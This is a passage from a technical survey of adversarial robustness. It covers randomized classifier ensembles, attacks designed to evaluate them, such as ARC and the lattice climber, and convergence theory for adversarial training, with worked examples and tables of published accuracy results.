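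The same argument shows that always choosing a randomized classifier's most likely label at most doubles the adversarial risk, for any number of classes. If the randomized classifier has a risk of 5%, at most 10% of the inputs can have a worst-case error probability of 1/2 or more, and the deterministic version classifies all the others correctly under every allowed attack. Randomization can therefore reduce risk substantially only where the best randomized classifier still fails often. All the examples with gaps close to 1/2 have a randomized risk of at least 1/2.

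If the attacker can't change two inputs with different labels into the same input, the gap is zero, and randomizing can help only by making up for the limits of the available models. Any benefit on clear photographs of different objects more likely comes from this, since small changes rarely make two such photographs identical. Whether randomized ensembles of neural networks achieve this benefit depends on how well they withstand attacks designed for them, which must be tested experimentally.

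### Repeated attempts and fixed draws

Adversarial risk measures the expected error on a single query. This measure is suitable when the defender cares about the long-run error rate or the attacker gets only one chance. But someone trying to upload a banned image may be able to resubmit it until the classifier makes a mistake. Keane Lucas and colleagues studied such an attacker in 2023. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues mention that work when explaining why they consider only the expected error.

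In the pentagon, the randomized classifier resists one attempt with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4 and five with probability of about 3%, if it makes a fresh draw each time. The best deterministic classifier protects 40% of the inputs however often the attacker tries, so randomizing is better against one attempt but worse against two. The same is true in the linear example, where the mixture's robust accuracy falls from 75% against one attempt to 62.5% against two, while the best linear classifier stays at 66.7%.

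A defender can remove this weakness by making the random draws once, before release, and answering every query with the majority vote of the resulting models. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, propose this as a general way to derandomize a robust classifier. They also mention a reason unrelated to attackers: people affected by an important decision should get the same answer when they submit the same input.

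The number of draws needed follows from a standard probability bound. Suppose the randomized classifier is correct with probability at least 1/2 + γ at every altered version of n inputs, and each input has at most k altered versions. With m independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality says that the majority is wrong at any particular version with probability at most $e^{-2\gamma^2m}$. There are at most nk versions, so the chance that the vote fails at any of them is at most $nk\,e^{-2\gamma^2m}$. This is below 1 when

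$$m>\frac{\ln(nk)}{2\gamma^2},$$

and some set of m draws then gives a vote that is right everywhere. If the classifier is correct 70% of the time and there are 1,000 inputs with a million altered versions each, 260 draws are enough. About 317 draws bring the chance of picking a bad set below 1%. Knowing the fixed draws doesn't help the attacker, because a good set has no errors at any of these versions.

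The logarithm keeps the number of draws manageable for small threat sets, but image threat sets are enormous. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and with a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, each can take up to 17 values. For 1,000 images, the formula gives about 109,000 draws. The bound is pessimistic because it treats errors at neighbouring images as unrelated, so far fewer draws may be enough in practice. Reducing the number of possible alterations also lowers the bound, and Ahmadi and colleagues discuss defenses that do this by rounding pixel values to a short list of levels.

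They tested derandomization on Random Projection Filters, an earlier defense that puts random filters into a network, and found that it improved robustness against several attacks. The vote can improve robustness because it turns a 70% chance of a correct answer into near certainty, but it also turns a 30% chance into near-certain failure. The overall effect therefore depends on how many inputs have a chance above 1/2 and how many have one below. In the pentagon example, every input has a chance of exactly 1/2, and fixing the draws can protect at most two of the five.

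## Do randomized ensembles withstand attacks designed for them?

Pinot and colleagues followed their theorem on randomization with a training method, boosted adversarial training. The defender trains one network by ordinary adversarial training. It then attacks this network on every training image and trains a second network on the altered images, without attacking the second network. The second network approximates a best response to the attack on the first, so an alteration that fools one should fail against the other. In their main experiment, the defender draws the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

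On CIFAR-10, the pair had an accuracy of 0.55 against a PGD attack adapted to the mixture, compared with 0.42 for the adversarially trained network alone. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the figures were 0.40 and 0.26. The attack ran for 100 steps, five times as many as in training. Pinot and colleagues nevertheless cautioned that their method had no certified guarantee.

### Training the whole mixture

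Meunier and colleagues tried to optimize the mixture directly. Their algorithm for a fixed list of models, described earlier, needs a nearly optimal attack on the mixture at every round. A second algorithm avoids the attack by sampling m random alterations $u_1,\dots,u_m$ of each input and replacing the worst one with a soft maximum,

$$\tau\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp\Big(\frac1\tau\sum_k q_k\,L(\theta_k,u_j,y)\Big)\Big),$$

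where $q_k$ is the probability of drawing model k. As τ falls to zero, this approaches the largest expected loss among the samples. It is smooth and convex in the probabilities, so fast gradient methods can minimize it. The catch is the sampling error, for which their bound grows like $e^{1/\tau}$ when the loss is at most 1. At τ = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000.

Networks for CIFAR-10 were trained with a heuristic algorithm. Each step attacks a batch of images with PGD against the current mixture, then updates one randomly chosen network on the attacked images. The algorithm also occasionally updates the mixture's probabilities. Mixtures of ResNet-18 networks (a standard image architecture) beat a single adversarially trained one by a little more than one percentage point. Training took about four times as long with two networks, eight times with three and twelve times with four.

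### Why PGD missed the weak points

Randomized classifiers are awkward to attack because the gradient changes with every draw. Attackers usually handle this with expectation over transformation, which averages over several draws before each step. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), for example, tests defenses by averaging up to ten queries at a time in its main comparison. For an ensemble, the attacker knows the probabilities and can compute the average exactly instead of sampling. Pinot and colleagues did this, so their evaluation followed the accepted advice.

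The trouble lies in what the attack averages. Maximizing the expected error would be correct, but the attack, like training, uses a smooth surrogate. For linear models with weight vectors $w_i$ and logistic loss, the gradient of the expected loss is

$$-\,y\sum_i q_i c_i w_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the probability that model i gives to the wrong label. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, point out that this is the gradient of a single linear classifier whose weights are a weighted sum of the members' weights. PGD on the expected loss therefore attacks an averaged model that the defender never uses.

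An example with two linear models shows what can go wrong. A correctly classified input lies at the centre of a circle of radius 1, which is the attacker's Euclidean budget. The two models are equally likely, and their boundaries are lines at a distance of 0.8 from the input, one to the upper right and one to the lower right. The shortest paths to the lines are 120 degrees apart, and the lines cross 1.6 to the right of the input, outside the circle, so the attacker can fool either model but not both at once. Each model's margin is the input's distance from its line, counted as negative once the input has crossed it.

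| Move of length 1 | Margin of model 1 | Margin of model 2 | Models fooled | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight toward line 1 | −0.2 | 1.3 | Model 1 | 0.52 |
| Straight toward line 2 | 1.3 | −0.2 | Model 2 | 0.52 |
| Directly right, between them | 0.3 | 0.3 | Neither | 0.55 |

The move with the highest average cross-entropy fools neither model. An attacker who finds it will conclude that the ensemble is perfectly robust on this input, when the true error probability under attack is 1/2. Searching harder for the maximum doesn't help. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's experiments, an ensemble's measured accuracy rose from 61.10% to 62.95% when they gave PGD ten random restarts, although extra restarts should make an attack stronger. The attack can also stall because the models' gradients point in opposite directions and cancel. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019)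 warned that attacking the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, independently broke the defense with a smaller change to the attack. They report that the original attack averaged the two networks' raw scores, although the defense picks one network at random and uses its prediction. They averaged the networks' probabilities instead. In the two-line picture, averaging the scores favours the useless move to the right however confident the models are. If the scores are five times as large, averaging the probabilities favours a move that fools one model. On CIFAR-10, the change cut the ensemble's accuracy under attack from 60.72% to 37.37%, below the 45.08% of an adversarially trained network with the same architecture.

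### Attacking one member at a time

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack is called ARC, for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers. Against linear models it works as follows.

1. Start from the unaltered input and take the models in order, beginning with the one the defender draws most often.
2. Find the direction of the shortest path to the current model's boundary.
3. If the boundary is within reach, add enough of this direction to the alteration so far that, after rescaling to the budget, the result fools the current model.
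4. Keep the new alteration unless it raises the ensemble's expected accuracy, and go on to the next model.

In the two-line picture, the first pass through these steps fools model 1. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if all the linear models classify an input correctly and some allowed alteration fools at least one of them, ARC finds such an alteration. PGD on the expected loss has no such guarantee. For deep networks, ARC approximates each network by a linear function near the current point, takes a small step and repeats.

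They rebuilt the ensembles of Pinot and colleagues with several architectures and data sets. The table gives accuracy in percent under an l-infinity budget of 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet).

| Data and network | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Ensemble, PGD on expected loss | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 49.23 | 59.27 | 44.59 |
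| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 49.02 | 57.82 | 42.93 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.73 | 61.61 | 47.43 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88 | 63.86 | 48.65 |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.55 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

Under ARC, the ensembles' apparent gain of 9 to 15 points becomes a loss in every row. This comparison looks slightly unfair because the single networks faced PGD instead. Dbouk and Shanbhag also ran a test that used ARC throughout and varied the probability of drawing each network. Accuracy was always highest when the defender used only the adversarially trained network.

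Ensembles trained to have different weaknesses did worse still. DVERGE trains networks to resist each other's adversarial examples. Each of three DVERGE networks correctly classified about 87% of the images altered to fool one of the others, but almost none of those altered to fool that network itself. Choosing among the three at random gave 43.36% accuracy under PGD on the expected loss and 14.88% under ARC.

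### Fooling several members at once

ARC can also miss a perturbation that fools both models. If both lines in the picture are moved to 0.49 from the input, they cross 0.98 to its right, just inside the circle. Moving directly right then fools both models, and PGD on the expected loss finds this move. ARC first moves toward line 1. To fool model 2, it then turns so far toward line 2 that model 1 is correct again, and it finishes with only one model fooled. It would give an accuracy of 1/2 where the true value is 0.

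Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre studied this problem in *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (2023) and proposed another attack, which the 2025 version of the paper, *Lattice Climber Attack*, develops further. They rotated one linear boundary relative to another through 180 degrees and found that each of the older attacks was better at some angles. Someone evaluating an ensemble should therefore at least run both of those older attacks and keep the worse result for each input.

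The lattice climber keeps a pool of models that it can fool with a single alteration and tries to add the others one by one. To check whether one alteration can fool a larger pool, it minimizes the average of max(margin, 0) over the pool's models. For linear models, this function is convex and reaches zero only when no model in the pool classifies the input correctly, so PGD with suitable settings finds a common alteration if one exists. If the search fails, the attack drops the newest model and tries the next.

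The attack ends with a pool that it can't enlarge, though a different pool might be bigger. Suppose there are four equally likely models, and the attacker can fool models 1, 2 and 3 together but can fool model 4 with only one other model, either 1 or 3. An attack that begins with models 1 and 2 goes on to fool three models, while one that begins with model 4 stops at two. With only two linear models, taking the more likely one first always gives the best attack. In general, finding the best attack is NP-hard.

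The guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, but Gnecco Heredia and colleagues report that their attack is better than earlier ones at fooling several members of the ensemble at once. They blame weak attacks for holding back research on randomized classifiers in general. Randomness in a model's predictions is one of the reasons RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses, gives for excluding a defense.

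### When a second model helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* exactly when two models are better than one. Let s be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either model but not both with the same alteration. Let b be the share on which one alteration fools both, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the shares on which the attacker can fool only model 1 or only model 2. If the defender draws model 1 with probability q, the adversarial risk is

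$$R(q)=s\max(q,1-q)+b+a_1q+a_2(1-q).$$

The graph of R consists of two straight pieces that meet at q = 1/2, so the lowest risk is at 0, 1/2 or 1. The best mixture of two models is therefore either half and half or no mixture at all. If the models' own risks are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the even mixture's risk is their average minus the matching penny gap, which is s/2 here:

$$R(1/2)=\frac{R_1+R_2-s}{2}.$$

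This is below both $R_1$ and $R_2$ exactly when $s>|R_1-R_2|$. For example, if both models have a risk of 0.5 and $s=0.2$, mixing them evenly lowers the risk to 0.4. If the second model's risk is 0.6 instead, the mixture's risk is 0.45, which is still slightly better than the first model alone, but at 0.7 the mixture no longer helps.

If the second model has a risk of 1, as Dbouk and Shanbhag say of boosted adversarial training, which doesn't train the second network to resist attacks on itself, mixing helps only if s exceeds $1-R_1$. Since s can't exceed $R_1$, mixing can't help when the first model's risk is 0.5 or less. Pinot and colleagues measured a risk of 0.58 for their first network, so s would have to exceed 0.42. On more than 72% of the inputs where the attacker can fool the first network, there would have to be no single alteration that fools both. That is unlikely, because alterations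 made for one network often work on another.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the original result without any new attack. On the 42% of images where the first network resisted PGD, an attacker can aim at the second network and leave at most 80% accuracy. On the other 58% it can aim at the first and leave at most 20%. The ensemble's accuracy under attack is therefore at most

$$0.42\times0.8+0.58\times0.2=0.452,$$

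well short of the reported 0.55. Attacking each network separately would have exposed the problem. The choice of probabilities was another warning sign, since 0.8 and 0.2 can't be the only best mixture of two models.

With more models, the possible gain is larger. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if the models' risks in increasing order are $R_1\le\dots\le R_M$, any mixture has a risk of at least the smallest of the values $R_k/k$. A mixture of five models, each with a risk of 0.5, could in principle reach 0.1, but only if the attacker could never fool two of them at once. For three models, they give a short list of mixtures that always includes a best one. For more than three, they find the probabilities by gradient steps, given a sufficiently good attack.

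### What remains when compute is equal

After breaking the randomized defense, Zhang and colleagues built a deterministic ensemble that averages its members' scores, using a method they call margin boosting. An ensemble's margin at an altered input is the share of models that vote for the true label minus the largest share that vote for any one wrong label. The defender tries to maximize the smallest margin over all inputs and alterations, which is another zero-sum game. In each round, the attacker shifts weight toward the alterations that have fooled the most models so far, and the defender adds the model that does best against this weighting. After $T$ rounds, the smallest margin is within a constant times $1/\sqrt T$ of the best possible.

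This theorem assumes that the defender can find the best model each time. With neural networks, the practical version runs PGD against the ensemble so far and trains the next network on the resulting adversarial examples. Five ResNet-18 networks built this way had 54.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack. Five trained together as one large model had 51.73%, and a much deeper network with slightly more parameters had 52.32%. PGD is better suited to attacking this ensemble than a randomized one, because the averaged model it attacks is the one that makes the predictions. But each prediction requires running all five networks.

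Dbouk and Shanbhag object that a defender with that much computation could train a larger network instead. In their tests, a margin-boosted ensemble of four ResNet-20 networks used 324 million operations per image and had 46.34% accuracy under ARC, while a single MobileNetV1 used 312 million and had 46.22%.

Their own method, BARRE, trains ensembles for random draws. It begins with an adversarially trained network. Each new network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole mixture, including itself, so it keeps some robustness of its own. The algorithm also periodically recomputes the probability of drawing each network. The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, under ARC for methods that run one network per query. The ensembles have five members, or four for ResNet-18.

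| Network (operations per query) | One network | Independently trained networks | Margin-boosted networks, drawn at random | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (81 million) | 41.99 | 45.77 | 46.66 | 47.35 |
| MobileNetV1 (312 million) | 46.22 | 49.57 | 48.91 | 49.91 |
| ResNet-18 (1.1 billion) | 48.72 | 51.43 | 51.82 | 52.13 |

At equal computation per query, BARRE gains 3.4 to 5.4 points over a single network. Most of this gain comes from simply having several robust networks, since training them independently from different random starting weights already adds 2.7 to 3.8 points. These networks are about equally robust, the condition that boosted adversarial training failed to meet. The gain is still small compared with the theoretical limit. Five models as robust as the single ResNet-20 could reach 88% accuracy if the attacker could never fool two of them at once.

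BARRE also saves computation. Its five ResNet-20 networks are more robust than a single MobileNetV1 that needs nearly four times as many operations, although their accuracy on unaltered images is 2.7 points lower. BARRE's accuracy under attack is within 0.7 points of that of margin-boosted ensembles, which run every member, for every size tested. With four ResNet-18 networks, the two are practically equal (52.13% and 52.15%), even though BARRE runs only one of the four.

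This takes more training time and memory, because the defender has to train and store every network. The measured gain may also be too high, because ARC can miss alterations that fool several members together. That error can't occur with a single network, so a stronger attack could lower the ensembles' figures more than those of the networks they are compared with.

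## Does training converge when attacks are only approximate?

An attack that misses the worst alteration makes a model look more robust than it is, as happened with randomized ensembles. It can also harm training, because every weight update depends on the altered images the attack produces. The usual argument for training on those images relies on Danskin's theorem, and the argument has a gap even when the attack always finds the worst alteration.

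Write the worst-case loss on one image as $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}g(\theta,\delta)$, where g is the loss after the attacker adds δ, and S is the set of allowed alterations. John Danskin's theorem, from 1966, gives the slope of φ in any direction h:

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta).$$

S*(θ) is the set of alterations that maximize g at θ. The theorem requires S to be closed and bounded, and the gradient of g with respect to θ to be continuous. If only one alteration maximizes g, φ is differentiable at θ, and its gradient equals that of g with the alteration held fixed. For example, let g = θδ − δ²/2 with δ between −5 and 5. At θ = 3 the best alteration is δ = 3, and the slope of g with δ fixed there is 3. The worst-case loss near this point is θ²/2, whose slope at θ = 3 is also 3.

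When several alterations maximize the loss, a step against the gradient at one of them may not lower the worst-case loss, even if that gradient isn't zero. Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion from the theorem that such a step always lowers it, which would mean that an attack needs to find only one of the worst alterations.

### When two attacks tie

Suppose the network has two weights, and two alterations of an image tie for the highest loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is (1, 2) at one alteration and (1, −2) at the other. If the weights change by small amounts θ₁ and θ₂, the two losses change by about θ₁ + 2θ₂ and θ₁ − 2θ₂, so the worst-case loss changes by about θ₁ + 2|θ₂|.

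A step of size η against the gradient (1, 2) lowers the loss under that attack by 5η but raises the loss under the other by 3η. Because the two attacks are tied, the worst-case loss rises by 3η. A smaller learning rate makes this rise smaller but doesn't prevent it. A step along (−1, 0) lowers both losses by η. More generally, when two attacks tie, a small step against one gradient raises the worst-case loss if the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart.

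Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) identified the error in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. The original proof puts h = +∇g into Danskin's formula and finds a slope of at least ‖∇g‖², which proves that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient. A smooth function would then fall in the opposite direction, but the worst-case loss can have a kink where it rises in both directions. The simplest case, which Cevher (2023) uses in *Mathematics of Data*, is the maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1, which equals |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximizer, but a step against the gradient for δ = 1 raises the loss.

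Exact ties may be rare in practice, but at a fixed learning rate, near ties can also make a step raise the worst-case loss. If the second alteration's loss starts lower by s, this happens whenever 3η exceeds s. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found many maxima with almost equal losses. These maxima were about as far apart as random points in the threat set.

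Still, a method can make progress overall without descending at every step. The table continues the example with a learning rate of 0.1. PGD training steps against whichever attack currently causes the higher loss, and against (1, 2) if they tie.

| Step | Weights in PGD training | Worst-case loss, PGD training | Worst-case loss, steps along (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (−0.1, −0.2) | +0.3 | −0.1 |
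| 2 | (−0.2, 0) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | (−0.3, −0.2) | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| 4 | (−0.4, 0) | −0.4 | −0.4 |

After each pair of steps, the sideways movements cancel and the two methods are level. The extra jumps shrink with the learning rate. This may be part of why, as Cevher remarks, the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

Latorre and colleagues' own method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), looks for a step that lowers the loss for all the tied attacks at once. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) writes it as follows.

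1. Run PGD from M different starting points to get M versions of the altered batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for each version.
3. Find the weighted average of these gradients that has the smallest length, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.
4. Divide this average by its length and step in the opposite direction.

In the example, the weighted averages of the gradients are (1, 4a − 2) for a between 0 and 1. The shortest is (1, 0), at a = 1/2, so DDi steps in the direction (−1, 0). If the shortest average is zero, as it is for |θ| at θ = 0, no direction lowers the worst-case loss to first order. Each DDi update takes about M times as much computation as an update in ordinary PGD training.

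Latorre and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, DDi gained robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable, for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalization (a standard rescaling of a network's internal values). Most image networks use batch normalization and the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. Latorre and colleagues found that PGD training was still better for those networks, and they say current theory can't explain why.

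On text, DDi's apparent gains were mostly an artefact. Raina and colleagues, including Cevher, a co-author of the DDi paper, used DDi to train the language model DeBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They then attacked the classifier by changing words or characters. The table gives its accuracy under attack, in percent.

| Attack | Ordinary training | DDi | DDi, attack with calibrated confidence |
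|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4 | 39.2 | 31.8 |
| TextFooler | 17.8 | 56.5 | 18.4 |
| PWWS | 20.4 | 61.1 | 23.1 |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1 | 66.7 | 22.9 |

The DDi model gave its chosen label a probability of 99.97% on average, so small changes to the text barely changed the probabilities and the attacks had little to guide their search. For the last column, the attacker divided the model's scores by a constant, which makes the probabilities less extreme without changing any prediction. The attacker then ran the search on this rescaled model and submitted the results to the original.

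Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to the division by length in the fourth step of the algorithm. Without that division, the average confidence was 96.98%. Adding the same division to ordinary training, with no attacks, raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 47.2%, and calibration lowered it again to 18.8%. This doesn't prove that the gains on CIFAR-10 were also illusory, but someone should repeat those measurements with calibrated attacks.

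### Measuring how good an attack is

PGD rarely finds an exact maximum, and nobody knows the true maximum for comparison. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a substitute that is easy to compute. If the original image is x⁰, the attacked image is x, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is v, their measure is

$$c(x)=\max_{\|x'-x^0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}(x'-x)\cdot v=\varepsilon\|v\|_1-(x-x^0)\cdot v .$$

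This measure is the further increase in loss that the attacker could get within the budget if the loss were linear from the current point. It is never negative, and smaller values are better.

Suppose an image has two pixels, ε = 0.1, the gradient v is (3, −1), and the attack has so far added the perturbation (0.1, 0.05). Then ε‖v‖₁ = 0.4 and the inner product of the perturbation and the gradient is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, so c = 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. All of this comes from the second pixel, where the perturbation is 0.05 but should be −0.1, a gap of 0.15 at a slope of magnitude 1. If the attack closes that gap and the signs of the gradient stay the same, c falls to 0. With the same gradient and no perturbation, c would be 0.4.

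Wang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD, varying the step size between networks. The more robust networks had lower values of c at the end of training, although the losses on their attacked images were almost the same. But a low c doesn't prove that an attack is good.

If the loss is concave in the image, the attack's loss is within c of the maximum. Otherwise, c can be zero even at an attack that minimizes the loss. For example, let the loss be g = θδ², with δ between −1 and 1 and θ = 1. An attack that starts at δ = 0 stays there because the gradient with respect to δ is zero, and c = 0. The gradient with respect to θ is δ² = 0, so training doesn't change θ either, although the worst-case loss is 1 and lowering θ would reduce it. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that training can stall in this way when the attack returns a point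 that isn't optimal. A random start, as in PGD training, avoids this particular problem.

The measure also shrinks when the network is very confident. Suppose a two-class network classifies an image correctly with a margin of 0.2. Multiplying its scores by 100 changes none of its predictions, but the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the original margin falls from 0.45 to 0.0000002 in size. Even before the attack changes the image, c shrinks by the same factor. An overconfident model like the one Raina and colleagues examined could therefore make weak attacks look almost perfect.

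### A convergence bound with a floor

Wang and colleagues used this measure to prove that training with imperfect attacks approaches a stationary point, meaning weights where the gradient of the adversarial training loss is zero. They assume that the gradients change at a limited rate as the weights or images change. They also assume that the loss is strongly concave in the image, meaning that it curves downward everywhere in the threat set with at least some curvature μ. If every attack has c ≤ δ, then after T updates with a suitable learning rate

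$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\,\|\nabla \phi(\theta_t)\|^2\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2K^2\delta}{\mu}.$$

Here φ is the worst-case loss averaged over the training images, Δ is its starting value minus its minimum, and σ² is the variance of the noise from using small batches. The constant L bounds how fast the gradient of φ changes, and K bounds how fast the weight gradient changes as the image changes.

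The bound's first term halves when the number of updates quadruples. The second term depends on the attack and does not shrink with more training. With σ = 1, L = Δ = 3, K = 1 and μ = 0.5, the bound is 12/√T + 4δ. If δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.16 after 10,000 updates and 0.10 after 40,000, and it stays above 0.04 however long training continues.

The floor exists because approximate attacks introduce an error at every update. Strong concavity implies that an attacked image with c ≤ δ lies within √(δ/μ) of the true worst image, so the weight gradient is wrong by at most K√(δ/μ). This error can push the weights in the same direction every time, so it may not average out over many updates as batch noise does. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) derives a similar bound, in which the floor depends on how many iterations the attacker runs.

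The shrinking term in Wang and colleagues' bound is proportional to σ, so noisier gradients slow training down. Doubling σ quadruples the number of updates needed to reach the same accuracy. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports that adversarial training produces larger and more variable gradients than ordinary training, and proposes limiting how much each image contributes to the batch gradient.

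Training can converge to a stationary point without producing a robust network. With two equally common classes, a two-layer ReLU network whose weights are all zero gives each class a probability of 1/2 for every image, so all attacks are equally effective and c = 0. The gradient with respect to every weight is also zero. Both sides of the bound could therefore be zero, even though the network is no more accurate than random guessing. The same objection applies to *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale* (2022), which analyses training across many machines and also defines success as a small gradient. Ruling out bad stationary points requires further assumptions. For example, *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) proves that training very wide networks reaches a small worst-case loss on the training data.

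### Strengthening the attacks during training

Wang and colleagues noticed that c was much lower at epoch 10 of training (an epoch is one pass through the data) than at epochs 60 and 100. They suspected that strong attacks so early did more harm than good. To test this, they replaced PGD with the one-step FGSM attack for the first 20 of 120 epochs, and the final network was more robust.

They then turned this into a schedule. At epoch t, PGD stops working on an image once c falls to

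$$c_t=\max\big(0.5-0.005\,t,\;0\big),$$

or after ten steps. The target is 0.5 at the start, 0.25 at epoch 50 and 0.1 at epoch 80. From epoch 100 on, it is 0, so the attack normally uses all ten steps. The table compares this schedule on CIFAR-10 with fixed-strength PGD training and with an earlier "curriculum" method that gradually increases the number of PGD steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack in the last column maximizes a margin instead of the cross-entropy. All figures are accuracies in percent.

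| Network and training | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, fixed strength | 66.31 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| Eight layers, curriculum | 72.40 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
| Eight layers, schedule based on c | 72.17 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| WideResNet, fixed strength | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| WideResNet, curriculum | 77.43 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| WideResNet, schedule based on c | 85.03 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

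The schedule raised accuracy by two to three points against PGD but by less than one against the Carlini–Wagner attack. On unaltered images, it raised the small network's accuracy by almost six points and lowered the large network's by about two.

The convergence theorem doesn't explain these gains. If the attack error varies over training, the same proof gives a floor that depends on the average error. The average target for this schedule is about 0.21, so using the strongest attacks from the beginning would lower the floor. The algorithm also doesn't enforce the theorem's condition, because ten steps may not be enough to reach the target. Wang and colleagues suggest that very hard examples early in training may stop a network from learning useful features, which their theorem doesn't address.

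### Is the loss strongly concave in the image?

The theorem needs strong concavity to guarantee that an image with a small c is close to the worst image. A strongly concave loss has exactly one maximum in the threat set, so this assumption would also rule out the ties that break Mądry and colleagues' argument. But Mądry and colleagues had already found many separate maxima. Along the line between two of them, the loss was convex, with a dip in the middle, whereas Wang and colleagues assume it is strongly concave.

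The assumption that the loss is strongly concave in the image is false for every ReLU network trained with cross-entropy, however small the budget. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of images into regions and computes its scores by a linear formula in each. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so within each region the loss is a convex function of the image and can't also be strongly concave. The assumption is false even for logistic regression, whose loss log(1 + exp(−margin)) is convex in the input.

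Wang and colleagues defend the assumption of strong concavity by citing work on distributional robustness by Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi. That work subtracts a penalty of γ‖δ‖² from the attacker's objective for an alteration δ. If the loss never curves upward by more than 10, subtracting 6‖δ‖² adds a downward curvature of 12, so the total is strongly concave with μ = 2. The argument works for smooth networks, but only in a game that penalizes distance. Under a hard budget, alterations inside the threat set carry no penalty, so the objective has no added term to make it strongly concave.

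So the bound proves little about the networks in the experiments. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply, but that adversarial training does produce robustness in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

### What general min-max theory can guarantee

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, whose work on the order of moves came up earlier, proved a bound that needs no concavity. They assume that the loss is smooth and that each attack's loss is within e of the true maximum. Ties are allowed, so the worst-case loss φ can have kinks, and the size of its gradient is no longer a good measure of progress. The slope of |θ|, for instance, is 1 or −1 however close θ comes to the minimum. They therefore measure the gradient of a smoothed version,

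$$\tilde\phi(\theta)=\min_{\theta'}\big[\phi(\theta')+\ell\|\theta'-\theta\|^2\big],$$

where ℓ limits how fast the gradients of the loss change. For |θ| with ℓ = 1, this equals θ² near zero, so at θ = 0.01 the slope is 0.02. With learning rate η and weight gradients no longer than G, they show that

$$\frac1T\sum_t\|\nabla\tilde\phi(\theta_t)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2\tilde\Delta}{\eta T}+2\eta\ell G^2+4\ell e,$$

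where Δ̃ is how far the smoothed loss starts above its minimum. If η shrinks like 1/√T, so do the first two terms, and the attack error again leaves a floor.

This restores much of the guarantee that was lost because the corollary is false. Individual steps may raise the worst-case loss, as in the table of tied attacks, but training still approaches a stationary point of the smoothed loss. However, e is the gap to the global maximum, which a defender usually can't measure. Wang and colleagues' c is easy to measure, but their bound relies on an assumption that ReLU networks violate.

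Other results don't require a good attack at every update and let the attacker take a single gradient step each time. In *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2020), Tianyi Lin, Chi Jin and Michael Jordan analysed this method with a much smaller step size for the defender than for the attacker. The loss can be any smooth function of the defender's weights but must be concave in the attacker's choice. The table shows how the number of gradient evaluations grows as r, the largest allowed size of the final gradient, shrinks. When the loss is concave but not strongly concave, they too measure the gradient of the smoothed loss. The number κ is ℓ/μ, which is large when the loss is only slightly concave.

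| Loss in the attacker's choice | Exact gradients | Gradients from random batches |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | κ²/r² | κ³/r⁴ |
| Concave | 1/r⁶ | 1/r⁸ |

Halving r multiplies the work by 4 or 16 in the strongly concave case, and by 64 or 256 in the concave case. Later algorithms improve on several of these rates.

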